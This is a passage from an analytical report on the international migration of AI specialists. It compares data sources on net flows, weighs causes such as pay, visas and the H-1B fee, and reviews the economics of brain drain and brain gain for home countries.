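| Singapore | 6,610 | −31 | −0.5% | 1.36 / 0.90 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | −0.1% | 0.17 / 1.09 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 | −0.4% | not shown / −0.35 |
| France | 18,820 | +1 | 0.0% | not shown / 0.16 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3,090 | +31 | +1.0% | 4.40 / 6.52 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | +0.2% | 1.04 / 0.62 |
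| United States | 220,520 | +312 | +0.1% | 1.22 / 0.92 |

Singapore loses a slightly larger share of its AI specialists than India does, although only India's losses make the news. South Korea also loses specialists on both measures, despite its high retention rate among NeurIPS authors. Most of the researchers it educates stay, but evidently few foreigners come to replace those who leave.

The two LinkedIn charts differ by more than rounding can explain. Canada gains 1.23 in one and 0.07 in the other. Ireland's 2.48 in the line chart should put it in the bar chart's top fifteen, but it is missing there. The method note doesn't explain the differences, and the charts may come from different versions of the data. No country in the table changes sign between the charts, so they are usable for the direction of a flow, but the second decimal may be unreliable, and for Canada even the first.

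Both charts put the UAE second, behind Luxembourg and far ahead of every other country. *UAE is magnet for AI professionals as countries compete for skilled workers* (2026), in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National, compared the UAE's 4.4 with 1.22 for the United States and 1.04 for Britain, which is correct as a comparison of gains per 10,000 LinkedIn members. The UAE is not among the fifteen countries with the highest share of AI talent on LinkedIn, so its share must be below 0.95 percent, and a gain of 4.4 per 10,000 members increases its number of specialists by at least 4.6 percent in a year. In absolute numbers, however, Zeki's data imply that the United States gained ten times as many authors and inventors as the UAE, and that Spain gained exactly as many as the UAE.

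### Why the sources disagree on Germany, France and Singapore

Sources differ on whether Germany is gaining or losing AI specialists. LinkedIn data show a gain, while Zeki's data imply that 29 more people left than arrived in 2025. Pal and colleagues rank Germany fourth in the world for AI researchers and engineers, with more than 17,000, and describe it as closing in on Britain. They also find 75,000 software and data professionals and nearly 25,000 people in the least technical tier.

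All three can be right. A net loss of 29 people from a stock of 48,520 is tiny, and one large university could replace them with a single year's graduates. About half of Germany's AI professionals earned their degrees there, so the country can expand its AI workforce without immigration. Foreign students also complicate the count. Indian enrolment in Germany recently rose by nearly 20 percent, and a student who arrives without AI skills and learns them there may count as a new entrant to the workforce but not as an arrival.

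Because the top tier is small, relabelling can have a large effect on it. If 4 percent of the 75,000 software and data professionals rewrote their profiles to mention deep learning, the language model would move 3,000 people up a tier. Germany's count of AI researchers and engineers would then grow by more than a sixth, though nobody had moved to the country or learned anything new. Relabelling also affects counts in other countries. Between 2019 and 2025, the share of LinkedIn members who count as AI talent more than doubled in India, even though the country was losing such people to migration. In the UAE, the number of members adding AI skills to their profiles grew 80-fold between 2016 and 2025. Some of them had taken courses, and others had probably added the skills because recruiters were searching for them.

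France looks weak in the same brief but stable in other sources. Pal and colleagues write that its national ranking has fallen significantly and that it has trouble keeping talent. They cite provisional government figures showing that long-term talent visas fell 7.9 percent in 2025, and 15.9 percent for salaried workers. But France's net flow in the Zeki data is one person, and LinkedIn data show a small gain.

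Visa figures leave out citizens of other EU countries, who can work in France without a visa, and they don't count departures. The 15.9 percent is for salaried workers in general, not just technology staff. Arrivals can fall while the net flow stays at zero if departures fall equally, and Stanford HAI reports that both have declined in most of the world. France can also drop in a ranking without losing specialists if Germany and the Netherlands grow faster.

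The share of home-educated specialists is just as ambiguous. It rose in France while the Indian and Chinese shares fell, and it rose in Germany from 46 to 49.8 percent. Pal and colleagues take the increase in several countries as a sign that investment in education is working. But in a group of 100 specialists with 46 educated at home, the share also rises to 50 percent if eight of those educated abroad leave. The reader needs the absolute numbers to tell whether a country's universities have improved or the country has become less attractive.

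Singapore has the most AI professionals per capita in the world, at 6.94 per 1,000 inhabitants, according to Pal and colleagues. Zeki, which uses a narrower definition, counts 1.1 per 1,000 and a net loss of 31 people in 2025, whereas LinkedIn reports a net gain. Singapore built its high density through decades of recruitment and education, so the density can stay high despite a loss in one year. Singapore may well be losing researchers and gaining engineers, since LinkedIn counts far more engineers than Zeki does. Its two strong universities also have many doctoral students and researchers on short contracts, who leave when their contracts end.

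Singapore's loss could be larger than 31, because Zeki does not cover China and may have missed people who moved there. The Chinese-educated share of Singapore's AI professionals fell from 15.3 to 10.8 percent between the two snapshots, and some of those people may have returned to China. Gains and losses among Zeki's 21 countries almost balance, which suggests that it records few moves to or from anywhere else. The same undercount could affect any country whose researchers leave for China.

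### Where the data run out

Nobody knows how many AI specialists leave most African countries each year. Zeki covers none of them. LinkedIn's published series includes only one African country, South Africa, with a net flow of −0.02 per 10,000 members. If South Africa had 10 million LinkedIn members, that would be a loss of 20 people. The actual movements could be much larger, because the figure is only the difference between arrivals and departures. For example, engineers could be arriving from Zimbabwe and Nigeria while South Africans leave for London.

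Pal and colleagues do better, with 11 African countries among their 84: Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, South Africa, Tunisia, Uganda and Zimbabwe. They required at least 1,000 people per country, which excludes Rwanda, Senegal and others. Even for the 11, stocks counted from online profiles leave out people without a profile, and a stock doesn't show how many people have left. The three-tier breakdown exists for only 29 of the 84 countries.

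Small numbers also limit the NeurIPS method. If a country educated ten of the sampled authors, one of them taking a job abroad changes its retention rate by 10 percentage points. Inferring origin from a first degree biases the results, because some of the strongest African students go abroad at 18. A Ghanaian who studies in Manchester and stays in Britain counts as a graduate Britain retained, and Ghana's loss is not recorded.

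A government can partly fill the gap by tracing its own graduates. Suppose a ministry looks for the 400 people who finished a computer science degree in the past five years and finds 300, of whom 180 work in the country. The retention rate is 60 percent among those found, and between 45 and 70 percent for the whole group, depending on how many of the missing 100 work in the country. Work-permit records from the main destination countries would narrow that range. The work is slow, but for much of Africa it would produce a better figure than any of the four international datasets.

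### The order in which to consult the sources

A reader with a strategy in hand should first check whether its author wants elite researchers, engineers or anyone who can use AI tools, because a figure for one group says little about the others. After that, the following order saves the most time:

1. **Zeki's data in the AI Index**, if the country is among the 21. They give a stock and a net flow for the same people. Multiply the printed flow by 12, divide it by the stock, and look in the next edition for a revised value, since late profile updates will change it.
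2. **LinkedIn's net rates in the same report**, as a check on direction for a wider group of workers. Look at both charts. If LinkedIn and Zeki disagree on the sign, say that the net flow is close to zero or differs between researchers and engineers.
3. **Carnegie Endowment's study**, if the strategy promises elite researchers or if China is a likely destination. Use it for retention and for changes since 2022, and don't present its net gains as annual flows.
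4. **The brief by Pal and colleagues**, for where a country's specialists studied and how many work at each technical level. For Nigeria, Kenya and most of the other African countries it covers, this is the place to start.
5. **National records**, such as graduate tracing, residence permits and tax data. They come last because they take longest to obtain, but they are the only source for a country that none of the others covers, and the best one for counting arrivals and departures separately.

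## Finding out why AI specialists leave

To choose policies that will keep AI specialists, a government needs to know why they leave as well as how many do. A new public supercomputer will keep few of those who leave because foreign companies pay more, and a tax break won't do much to keep those who leave because they lack computing power. Pay, visas, research funding and the job market often change in the same few years, so finding out which of them mattered takes a careful comparison.

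### Six causes a government can check

| Cause | Evidence that it matters | Weaker evidence often offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Departures rise as the pay gap widens, most of all where it widens most | A large pay gap |
| Computing power | Teams that get access to a large machine lose fewer people than similar teams that don't | Complaints about a shortage of chips |
| Colleagues and laboratories | More people leave a department after a leading researcher goes | Famous laboratories abroad |
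| Visas | Moves change soon after the rules do, mainly among the people the rules cover | A fall in total arrivals |
| Research funding | Teams that narrowly missed a grant lose more people than teams that narrowly won one | A budget cut in the same year |
| Work for juniors | Recent graduates leave more often where entry-level hiring has fallen most | High youth unemployment |

A survey of emigrants can help with all six, but only if it also includes people who stayed. If 70 percent of emigrants mention higher pay abroad, and 70 percent of those who stayed say they could earn more abroad too, pay does not explain why one group left and the other didn't.

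Pay gaps are easy to find but can be misleading. Pal and colleagues compare a median software salary of $12,000 in India with $131,450 in the United States, which is about eleven times as much before adjusting for India's lower prices. This gap helps explain why Indians move to the United States, but not why India's net loss of AI authors and inventors has shrunk by more than 90 percent, because the gap can hardly have closed that fast. High pay also doesn't stop people from leaving. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*, elite researchers keep moving between laboratories that already pay very high salaries. Pay may still be why they move, since a rival can always offer more.

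Computing power and colleagues are hard to separate from pay because the same companies offer all three. According to Stanford HAI, universities produced only one of 2025's notable models without a company, so a researcher who wants to build such a model almost has to join a company. *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, a 2023 paper, reports that company papers consistently had more impact than university papers over the previous decade. One explanation it offers is that companies hire top scientists from universities, but how much of the difference this accounts for is an open question.

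Employment of young software developers has fallen in the United States, which gives foreign graduates less reason to move there. In Europe, AI, data and analytics are the only technology jobs with growing entry-level demand, according to Pal and colleagues. A young German with AI skills therefore has better prospects at home than a young web developer, and a minister who quotes general figures for young programmers may misjudge why AI graduates leave.

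### The fall in arrivals in the United States

Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year. In September 2025, the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. The fee came too late to have caused most of the fall.

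If 100 people arrived in 2017, an 89 percent drop leaves 11. An 80 percent drop in the last year means 55 arrived the year before. So about half of the decline since 2017 had already happened by 2024.

The fee can explain only part of the 80 percent fall in arrivals that Stanford HAI reports. Suppose 100 specialists a month arrived from the start of 2024 until the fee took effect on 21 September 2025, and none arrived after that. Arrivals would fall from 1,200 in 2024 to about 867 in 2025, a drop of 28 percent. If Stanford HAI's figures compare calendar years, the fee accounts for at most about a third of the 80 percent, and in practice much less, because it did not cover everybody.

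It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to arrivals. Stanford HAI's web page for its chapter *Research and Development* (2026) illustrates the claim with a chart of net flows, which also fall when more people leave. If the percentages describe net flow, the monthly figure was about 130 in 2024. The net flow would then have dropped by about 195 between its 2022 peak and 2024, and by only 104 in the last year. A visa fee can deter arrivals, but it is unlikely to make people already in the country leave.

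Zeki Data (2025), which supplies these figures to Stanford HAI, published a report on 30 April 2025, nearly five months before the fee. According to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025), the company's chart showed that net flow into the United States had been falling since late 2022 and was already close to zero. Stanford HAI's later data from the same company still show a small net gain for 2025. Late profile updates could explain that upward revision, and they may shrink the 80 percent in the same way.

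The table sets the main explanations against these dates.

| Change | When | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies hire less | From about 2022 | The start of the fall |
| US science funding cuts | From February 2025 | Part of the last year's fall |
| Fewer foreign students arrive | 2025 | Mostly falls still to come |
| $100,000 fee | From September 2025 | At most about a third of the last year's fall |
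| Other countries invest in their own AI | Gradually | Some of the fall in any year, which makes it hard to test |

Pal and colleagues report that arrivals of Indian students fell by 46 percent in a year and arrivals of Chinese students by 26 percent. The US government has also proposed limiting students' stays to fixed periods, which would cut off a route that lets science and engineering graduates work for up to 36 months after their degree. Most new students have not yet published or invented anything in AI, so few of those who did not arrive in 2025 would have appeared in Zeki's data that year. The decline should affect Zeki's counts later, and the effect could be large because two thirds of master's graduates in AI-related software subjects in the US are non-residents.

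The court battle over the fee may eventually allow a better test. A federal judge struck down the fee in June 2026, and the Department of Homeland Security responded by proposing a $103,265 fee through the ordinary rule-making process (Bureaucracy Times, *A Court Struck Down the $100,000 H-1B Fee*, 2026). In September, President Trump extended the original order to 21 September 2027 (The New Indian Express, *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring*, 2026). An appeals court in Boston was still reviewing the ruling then, and the fee does not apply to people already in the United States on student visas (Geo News, *Trump extends push for $100,000 H-1B visas by another year*, 2026).

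That exemption creates a comparison group. Researchers could compare how many AI specialists American companies hire directly from abroad with how many foreign graduates they hire from American universities, before September 2025, from then until June 2026, and afterwards. If hiring from abroad fell much further than hiring from universities and then recovered, the fee mattered. If both fell equally, the cause probably lies elsewhere. If hiring from abroad does not recover, that would prove little, since employers may have expected the fee to return. The administration has also added other restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners, according to *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (Anderson, 2026). These restrictions will make any comparison after September 2026 less clear.

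So far, none of this amounts to an exodus from the United States. BCG, using data on 221 million highly skilled people in all fields, concludes only that the country "is no longer extending its lead in AI talent".

### Why more Chinese graduates work at home

Among the elite researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample who took their first degree in China, the share working in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Carnegie suggests this is likely because graduates can find jobs more easily in China's booming AI industry and because tighter American visa rules make it harder to leave, especially for graduate students in science and engineering.

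The visa restriction that Carnegie cites dates from June 2020, so it was already in force at the time of the 2022 sample. Its effect could still have been delayed, because a student it kept out in 2021 might not have published at a leading conference until several years later.

Carnegie's own figures better support the explanation about jobs. Chinese universities educated 46 percent of the sample in 2022 and 57 percent in 2025. Multiplying these percentages by the share who stayed gives the following split.

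| Share of all elite researchers in the sample | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Educated in China, working in China | 26% | 39% |
| Educated in China, working abroad | 20% | 18% |

The group abroad hardly shrank as a share of the total, and it has probably increased in number because the conference has grown. The retention rate rose mainly because far more people were doing elite research inside China. Chinese graduates' share of elite researchers in the United States is also 4 percentage points higher than in 2022. The visa rules may still have had an effect, since without them the group abroad might have grown as fast as the group at home.

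In Pal and colleagues' broader count of AI professionals, the Chinese-educated share fell from 10.6 to 7.7 percent in the United States and from 6.2 to 4.5 percent in France between April 2024 and September 2025. It also fell in Singapore, and the relative decline in all three countries was between 27 and 30 percent. American visa rules cannot directly explain the similar declines in France and Singapore. Better jobs in China could, but so could a change in how well the underlying career profiles cover Chinese graduates, or rapid growth in the number of Indian professionals, which lowers every other group's share.

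Some evidence suggests that conditions in the United States also push scientists to leave. Pal and colleagues cite research showing that departures of scientists of Chinese descent from the country rose by 75 percent after the China Initiative, a US government programme against economic espionage, began in 2018. This was years before the AI boom, which makes it harder to attribute all the returns to jobs.

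Many of the researchers behind DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI models unsettled American investors in early 2025, appear never to have left China. In a study published with Stanford HAI in June 2026, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of these, or 53.5 percent, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The records don't show whether they had ever tried to leave.

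Of the contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. This is not the rate at which Chinese emigrants return, because the study included only people who had contributed to papers by DeepSeek, a Chinese company. A researcher who settled in California and never worked with DeepSeek is missing from it. Many of the returns also followed short visits. Johnston and Zegart's 2025 version of the study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of the contributors with American ties had spent just one year in the United States. Many of them may have gone home because a fellowship ended.

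The researchers also found that a longer stay in the United States did not make people less likely to return. But only 13 authors had been there for five years or more. If nine of them went back, the margin of error on that share would be about 25 percentage points, so the researchers could easily have missed a real effect.

### Leaving the university without leaving the country

Migration statistics miss AI specialists who leave a university for a company in the same country. The best study of this group, *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), uses American data. It followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021 by matching publication records to US Census Bureau data on jobs and pay. It counted people as AI researchers if they had published more papers in AI or a neighbouring subject than in any other field. Employment records still cover scientists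 who stop publishing, whereas studies that rely on publications alone lose track of them.

The share of these researchers working outside universities rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. Pay at the top diverged sharply over the two decades. The figures below are in 2015 dollars.

| Pay at the threshold of the top 1 percent | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
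| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | $1,548,000 |

The gap grew about fivefold. Among scientists in all fields, it grew by only 75 percent, so a general rise in company pay does not explain the fivefold growth.

As the gap widened, the share of AI academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2 to 3.4 percent through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which works best with huge amounts of data and computing power. The rate at which academics under 40 left for large, long-established companies then rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent a year, while the rate for all other companies stayed flat. This pattern would be expected if computing power attracted them, but the large companies also paid the most, so the comparison can't separate the effect of computing power from that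 of pay.

To measure how moving to industry affects research, Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who joined companies with academics of the same age and field who moved to another university in the same year. Because both groups had chosen to change jobs, they were more alike than leavers and stayers would be, and their output had followed similar paths before the move. Three years afterwards, those who had joined companies were publishing about 65 percent fewer papers a year and earning 63 percent more, relative to the comparison group. Their patents rose by 530 percent, but from a low base, and their chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

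The comparison cannot fully rule out that people who choose a company had already decided to publish less. Companies also keep results secret, so fewer papers do not necessarily mean less research. The effect on a country's universities is similar either way, because other researchers and students can't read what a company doesn't publish.

*Measurement in AI Policy*, a 2020 workshop report, summarises a study which found that after AI professors left universities, graduates of those universities started fewer and weaker AI companies. The effect was largest when tenured professors had left four to six years before the students graduated. The study included only 363 AI entrepreneurs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

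Professors can sometimes avoid choosing between academia and industry by working part-time for a company. Akcigit and colleagues found that second jobs became more common among AI academics after 2017. But a New York University professor told Fortune (2025) that joint posts had since declined because companies were offering professors millions of dollars to work full-time. Other professors had noticed no change.

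#### When a foreign company opens a laboratory

A foreign company can draw researchers out of a smaller country's universities without any of them emigrating. Suppose an American company opens a laboratory in Lisbon and hires 20 of the city's 60 AI professors. None of them leaves Portugal, so the retention rate doesn't fall, and if the company also brings in ten people from abroad, Portugal records a net gain. Yet the universities have lost a third of their AI professors, and the American company decides what those 20 work on and what they may publish.

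Good examples of foreign companies hiring this way are easier to find than measurements of the effect. In 2013, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton sold a startup from his University of Toronto laboratory to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students. Meta recruits at an earlier stage. According to a press report that Parekh quotes in the newsletter *AI*, the company sometimes lets students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv join its AI laboratory while they take a doctorate at a local university. Some of the researchers who wrote the first paper on Llama, Meta's family of language models, came through this programme.

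These students may gain computing power that their universities could not afford, and their universities still award the doctorates. The laboratory may also keep people who would otherwise have moved to California. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, a 2021 study of moves from universities to technology companies, recommends comparing each person's work before and after the move with that of peers who remained in academia, to estimate what would have happened if the researchers had stayed. For a smaller country, the comparison should also include people who emigrated. An official could start more simply by counting the papers, doctoral graduates and vacant posts at local universities for five years before and after a laboratory opened, and doing the same for a similar city without one.

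### Blaming one cause when several changed

The most common mistake is to attribute the whole effect to one of several changes that happened together. For example, sources explain the fall in arrivals to the United States differently. Fortune (2026) suggests that China's growing momentum in AI may be contributing to it, Zeki blames funding cuts, weaker hiring and other countries' investment, and Pal and colleagues emphasise visas and student rules. Each explanation is plausible, but none of the three sources separates its own from the others.

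Governments make the same mistake when departures fall. Suppose a ministry raises researchers' salaries, sees annual departures fall from 200 to 120, and announces that the policy has kept 80 people at home. Over the same period, departures from a neighbouring country that changed nothing fell from 150 to 100, because foreign companies were hiring less. Without the raise, the ministry's own departures would probably also have fallen by a third, to about 133, so the policy probably kept about 13 people at home rather than 80.

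India could easily make this error today. In 2024 its government launched the IndiaAI Mission, which includes training for thousands of students, and the country's net loss of AI authors and inventors has become much smaller. If the mission had persuaded specialists to stay, one would expect fewer Indians to move to countries other than the United States too. Yet between April 2024 and September 2025, the Indian-educated share of AI professionals rose from 21.9 to 29.8 percent in Ireland and from 28.2 to 33.4 percent in the United Arab Emirates, according to Pal and colleagues. These shares cover a broader group than authors and inventors and can rise for other reasons, but they justify looking first at weaker American demand, which would have reduced India's losses with or without the mission.

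## Judging whether departures harm the home country

The departure of AI specialists is a brain drain only if it makes the home country worse off. Judging this requires comparing the country with what it would have been like if nobody had been able to leave, which nobody can observe. Older theories mostly predict a loss, newer ones allow for a gain, and researchers have found cases of both.

### Why a departure can cost the people who stay

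Bhagwati and Rodriguez (1975), in *Welfare-theoretical analyses of the Brain drain*, recommended considering separately the people who leave, those who stay and those in the destination country. The debate about brain drain is mainly about those who stay. Emigrants usually do well. Batista, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Brain drain or brain gain?*, a review in the journal Science, report that top academic achievers from five countries earned $35,000 to $79,000 more a year after emigrating. A government that still counts its emigrants as part of the nation might therefore welcome departures that slightly harm everyone else.

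In the simplest theory, the people who stay lose nothing when a specialist leaves. Suppose an engineer adds $50,000 a year to her country's output and earns $50,000. When she leaves, output falls by $50,000, but nobody has to pay her any more, so everyone else has as much as before. If she adds $80,000 and keeps $50,000, the other $30,000 benefits the people who stay, through the taxes she pays, the students she teaches and the colleagues who use her ideas, and they lose it when she leaves.

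In 1974, Jagdish Bhagwati and Koichi Hamada described how emigration can raise unemployment among graduates at home, a harm that doesn't depend on teaching or shared ideas. In their model, the state subsidises education, and graduates' wages do not fall when there are too many graduates. The chance to work abroad makes a degree more valuable, so more people study. Some of them cannot find work at home, and taxpayers have paid for their degrees. Graduates who stay may also demand higher pay because they compare themselves with colleagues abroad, which reduces employment further. Making emigrants repay their subsidies would therefore not fully compensate the country.

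### How the chance to leave can add skills

The economist Andrew Mountford argued in 1997 that a country may end up with more skilled people than before if the chance to emigrate leads more people to study and only some of them get to leave. Suppose graduates earn $12,000 a year at home and $40,000 abroad, and one in five gets to leave. The expected salary is 0.8 × 12,000 + 0.2 × 40,000, or $17,600, which may persuade people to study who would not have for $12,000.

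Whether the country gains depends on how many extra people train. If a share e of the population is trained and a fraction p of the trained people leaves, then, assuming that nobody else leaves:

trained share of those who remain = e(1 − p) ÷ (1 − ep)

Take a country where 10 percent of people are trained before anyone can emigrate, and then 20 percent of trained people start to leave.

| Share trained once people can leave | Trained share of those who remain |
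|---|---|
| 10% (no reaction) | 8.2% |
| 11% | 9.0% |
| 12.2% | 10.0% |
| 14% | 11.5% |

Training has to rise to about 12.2 percent to keep the trained share of the population the same, and to 12.5 percent to keep the same number of trained people. The country has lost skills if training reaches only 11 percent and gained them if it reaches 14 percent. The formula treats all trained people as equally able, so it understates the loss if the most able leave.

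Beine, Docquier and Rapoport (2008), in *Brain Drain and Human Capital Formation in Developing Countries*, studied 127 countries and found that better prospects of skilled emigration led more people to get an education. Doubling the chance of emigrating raised the trained share of a country's natives by about 5 percent after ten years and 23 percent in the long run. In a country where 10 percent of natives are trained, if emigration doubles from 10 to 20 percent, the trained share of those who remain falls from 9.1 to 8.6 percent after ten years but eventually reaches 10.1 percent. If emigration from the same country doubles from 30 to 60 percent, the share falls from 7.2 to 5.3 percent even in the long run.

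Their simulations for individual countries follow the same pattern. The countries that gained mostly had low levels of education, and less than a fifth of their skilled people had emigrated. China, India, Indonesia and Brazil gained modestly, while many small and medium-sized countries in Africa and Central America lost. More countries lost than gained, but the developing world as a whole gained because the winners were so large. The estimates come from comparing countries that differ in many other ways, so they are more useful for judging the general pattern than the effect on any one country.

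Docquier, one of the three economists behind that study, later concluded in *The brain drain from developing countries* (IZA World of Labor, 2014) that most developing countries lose more skilled people than would be best for their incomes, particularly small countries and those in Central America and sub-Saharan Africa. The prospect of earning more abroad also does little to raise skills where families cannot pay for schooling.

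Bhagwati, Hamada and Mountford all expected that more people would study if they had the chance to emigrate. In Bhagwati and Hamada's model, many of the extra graduates who stay have no job, while in Mountford's they make the country more productive. An official therefore has to look at graduates' jobs as well as their numbers.

### Evidence from nurses, soldiers and programmers

Since the Beine study, economists have studied sudden changes in the rules about who may emigrate, which allow better comparisons. Between 2000 and 2006, when the United States expanded its visas for foreign nurses, 26,835 Filipino nurses moved there and 113,775 people qualified as nurses in the Philippines. Batista and colleagues cite an estimate of nine new nurses for each one who left, whereas the raw totals give about four. Some of the 113,775 would have become nurses anyway, but the Philippines still had a net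 gain in nurses as long as fewer than 86,940 would have.

Most of the extra nursing students had switched from other degrees, according to an update by several of the same economists (Yang, Batista and colleagues 2026, in *International Migration*). More of them finished their degrees, so the total number of graduates also rose. The Philippines may still have lost future engineers or teachers, and some trained nurses ended up in call centres. Nobody has established whether those nurses would have had better jobs without the visas.

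Yang and colleagues describe two smaller cases. When the British Army began requiring schooling of its Nepalese Gurkha recruits, eligible young men stayed in school over a year longer on average, and the great majority remained in Nepal. In Fiji, discrimination against citizens of Indian descent led many to study so they could qualify to emigrate. Fiji gained 1.1 skilled workers for each one who left, a small net gain.

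The case closest to AI is India's software industry. *The IT Boom and Other Unintended Consequences of Chasing the American Dream* (Khanna and Morales, 2024) uses changes in the cap on H-1B visas, which the US Congress raised sharply in 1999 and cut in 2004, to study how Indian students and workers responded to American job prospects. It compares courses at 437 Indian colleges by how many of their graduates already worked in the United States, since students on well-connected courses had most to gain from extra visas. When the cap rose, enrolment grew more on the well-connected courses. The comparison allows for changes at each college and for local demand for each subject, so a general boom in Indian computing does not explain the result. Young workers also moved into computing when American prospects improved, while older ones hardly reacted.

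Khanna and Morales then built a model of the US and Indian economies and compared actual migration from 1995 to 2010 with a scenario in which migration was half as large. In the model, actual migration resulted in about 260,000 more Indian computer workers in the United States and about 513,000 more in India by 2010 than the scenario with less migration. The table gives the effect on India under different assumptions.

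| Assumption | Computing workforce in India | IT output in India | Welfare of people in India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | +42% | +25% | +0.066% |
| Students and workers do not react | −10% | −10% | −0.053% |
| Emigrants never return | +19% | +12% | +0.037% |
| Weaker spillovers (0.1) | not given | +19% | −0.010% |
| No spillovers | not given | +15% | −0.064% |

Spillovers here are the productivity gains that computer workers bring to the whole industry. Their strength in the main model is 0.226, so 10 percent more computer workers make the industry about 2 percent more productive. A straight line between the results for 0.1 and 0.226 puts India's break-even point at about 0.12. Below that, India's IT industry still grows, but the country loses because too many people have gone into computing. This is close to Bhagwati and Hamada's result, although the model has no unemployment.

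The gain for India is also small, at about $1,100 a year for each extra migrant, and computer workers in India earn 12 percent less than they would with half the migration. India had other advantages, including good engineering schools, English-speaking graduates and existing links with Silicon Valley, and the visas lasted only three to six years, so many people had to return. Few countries have all of these advantages, so the Indian result shows what can happen but is a poor forecast for a country such as Ghana.

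Batista and colleagues also report losses. In Italy, a one-standard-deviation increase in the emigration of young skilled people after a recession reduced new firm creation by 4.8 percent. When workers from Eastern Europe's new EU members could move west, labour costs at firms in their home countries rose by 7 percent and the firms' productivity fell by 6 percent. The losses faded as the firms adjusted, so a study that covers only the first few years after departures may overstate the lasting harm.

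### Money sent home, returners and joint research

Emigrants can also help their country from abroad. Household surveys in eleven destination countries suggest that emigrants with a degree send more money home than those without, about $1,000 a year compared with $750. Most of the best evidence on what families do with the money comes from less educated migrants. When exchange rates raised the foreign earnings of emigrants from some Filipino provinces, those provinces became richer and their people better educated. Remittances matter less for AI, because payments of this size can cover a family's school fees but can't replace a laboratory.

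Returning scientists bring back something closer to what the country lost. When African scientists trained in the United States went home, their colleagues who had never left published 12 percent more, apparently because they gained knowledge and contacts from the returners. Scientists whose Fulbright fellowships required them to leave the United States afterwards were cited 90 percent more in their home countries than a comparison group. In an Indian office of a large multinational, employees assigned to managers who had returned from abroad filed more US patents. These gains depend on people coming back, and the African result applies only where returners have colleagues to work with.

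The evidence is mixed on whether emigrants who stay abroad benefit their home country. After changes in European mobility rules, a 1 percent rise in emigration was followed by a 0.64 percent rise in patent applications in the home country within two years. Chinese scholars who had worked in other countries had 7.3 percent more collaborators than those who had not. But joint research between the EU's new eastern members and other countries fell after enlargement, because the researchers with foreign contacts left. A small country with only a few well-connected AI researchers could easily see the same decline.

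The kind of work emigrants do also matters. Indian, Chinese, Israeli and Taiwanese IT workers abroad helped finance and build the IT industry at home, whereas top academic achievers from Ghana, New Zealand and three Pacific countries very rarely helped businesses in this way. AI specialists could resemble either group. A founder in California may later open an office in Accra, but a professor in Toronto is more likely to help by writing papers with researchers at home.

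### Whether AI specialists are different

The evidence from Batista and colleagues covers nurses, doctors, IT workers, inventors and scientists, without singling out AI specialists. American research on AI professors who joined companies found that their students founded fewer and weaker AI companies, but it measures the loss to a university, not to a country. The case for treating AI differently therefore rests mostly on reasoning from other professions.

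AI specialists are a tiny part of any population, so e is close to zero and the formula simplifies to 1 ÷ (1 − p), the factor by which training has to grow. According to the Carnegie Endowment's figures for where elite researchers work, South Korea retains 77 percent of those it educated, so it would have to train 30 percent more of them than if nobody could leave. Europe retains 60 percent and would have to train 67 percent more. Recruiting foreigners reduces the extra training needed, but a country that few foreigners want to move to has to rely on its own students.

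Students can also respond more slowly in AI than they did in India, where a student could learn to program in a few years and find work with an exporter. An elite AI researcher usually needs a doctorate, which requires a supervisor. The Philippines expanded nursing quickly because its private colleges could add places, and Yang and colleagues think such flexible training is probably necessary for the home country to gain from emigration. In AI, the people who would train newcomers are often the ones foreign employers want most.

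Suppose a country has eight professors who can supervise doctorates in AI, and each graduates one student a year. If three leave and nobody replaces them, the country trains 30 fewer people over the next ten years. If 60 percent of those people would have stayed, the country loses 18 specialists in addition to the three professors. When an engineer leaves a company, by contrast, the country loses only that person's skills, and the company can often hire a replacement the same year.

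Spillovers may also be weaker in a small country. Researchers learn from people they work beside, and a group may need a minimum size to run a seminar, share equipment and win large grants. If that minimum is ten, a group of fifteen can lose three people with little harm, but a group of eleven cannot. Khanna and Morales's result suggests that a country with spillovers below the break-even point loses even if the chance to emigrate fills its computing courses. The sources above contain no equivalent figure for AI, and the break-even point could be higher than for software because AI tools are useful in many industries. Published papers also bring new ideas to a country even if nobody returns, although companies publish less than universities.

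A country with little computing power loses less when an AI specialist leaves, because the specialist may produce little at home, but the departure is still a loss if the specialist could have done useful work without a supercomputer. An economist once asked Bhagwati and Rodriguez why anyone should worry if doctors who drove taxis in Manila emigrated. They replied that the doctors were probably only waiting for an American permit, and without that prospect would eventually have opened practices in smaller towns. Likewise, an AI specialist in Nairobi who cannot train a large model might have built something smaller without the prospect of emigrating. With $1 million of early funding, PBR Life Sciences, a company based in Lagos and London, used AI to cut the time needed to put African medical records into a standard format from eight or nine months to 20 minutes.

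India's gain also depended on jobs for those who failed to get a visa. Where companies now hire fewer junior workers, a student who trains for AI and stays at home may have a harder time finding work than an Indian programmer did in 2000.

### Africa as the hard case

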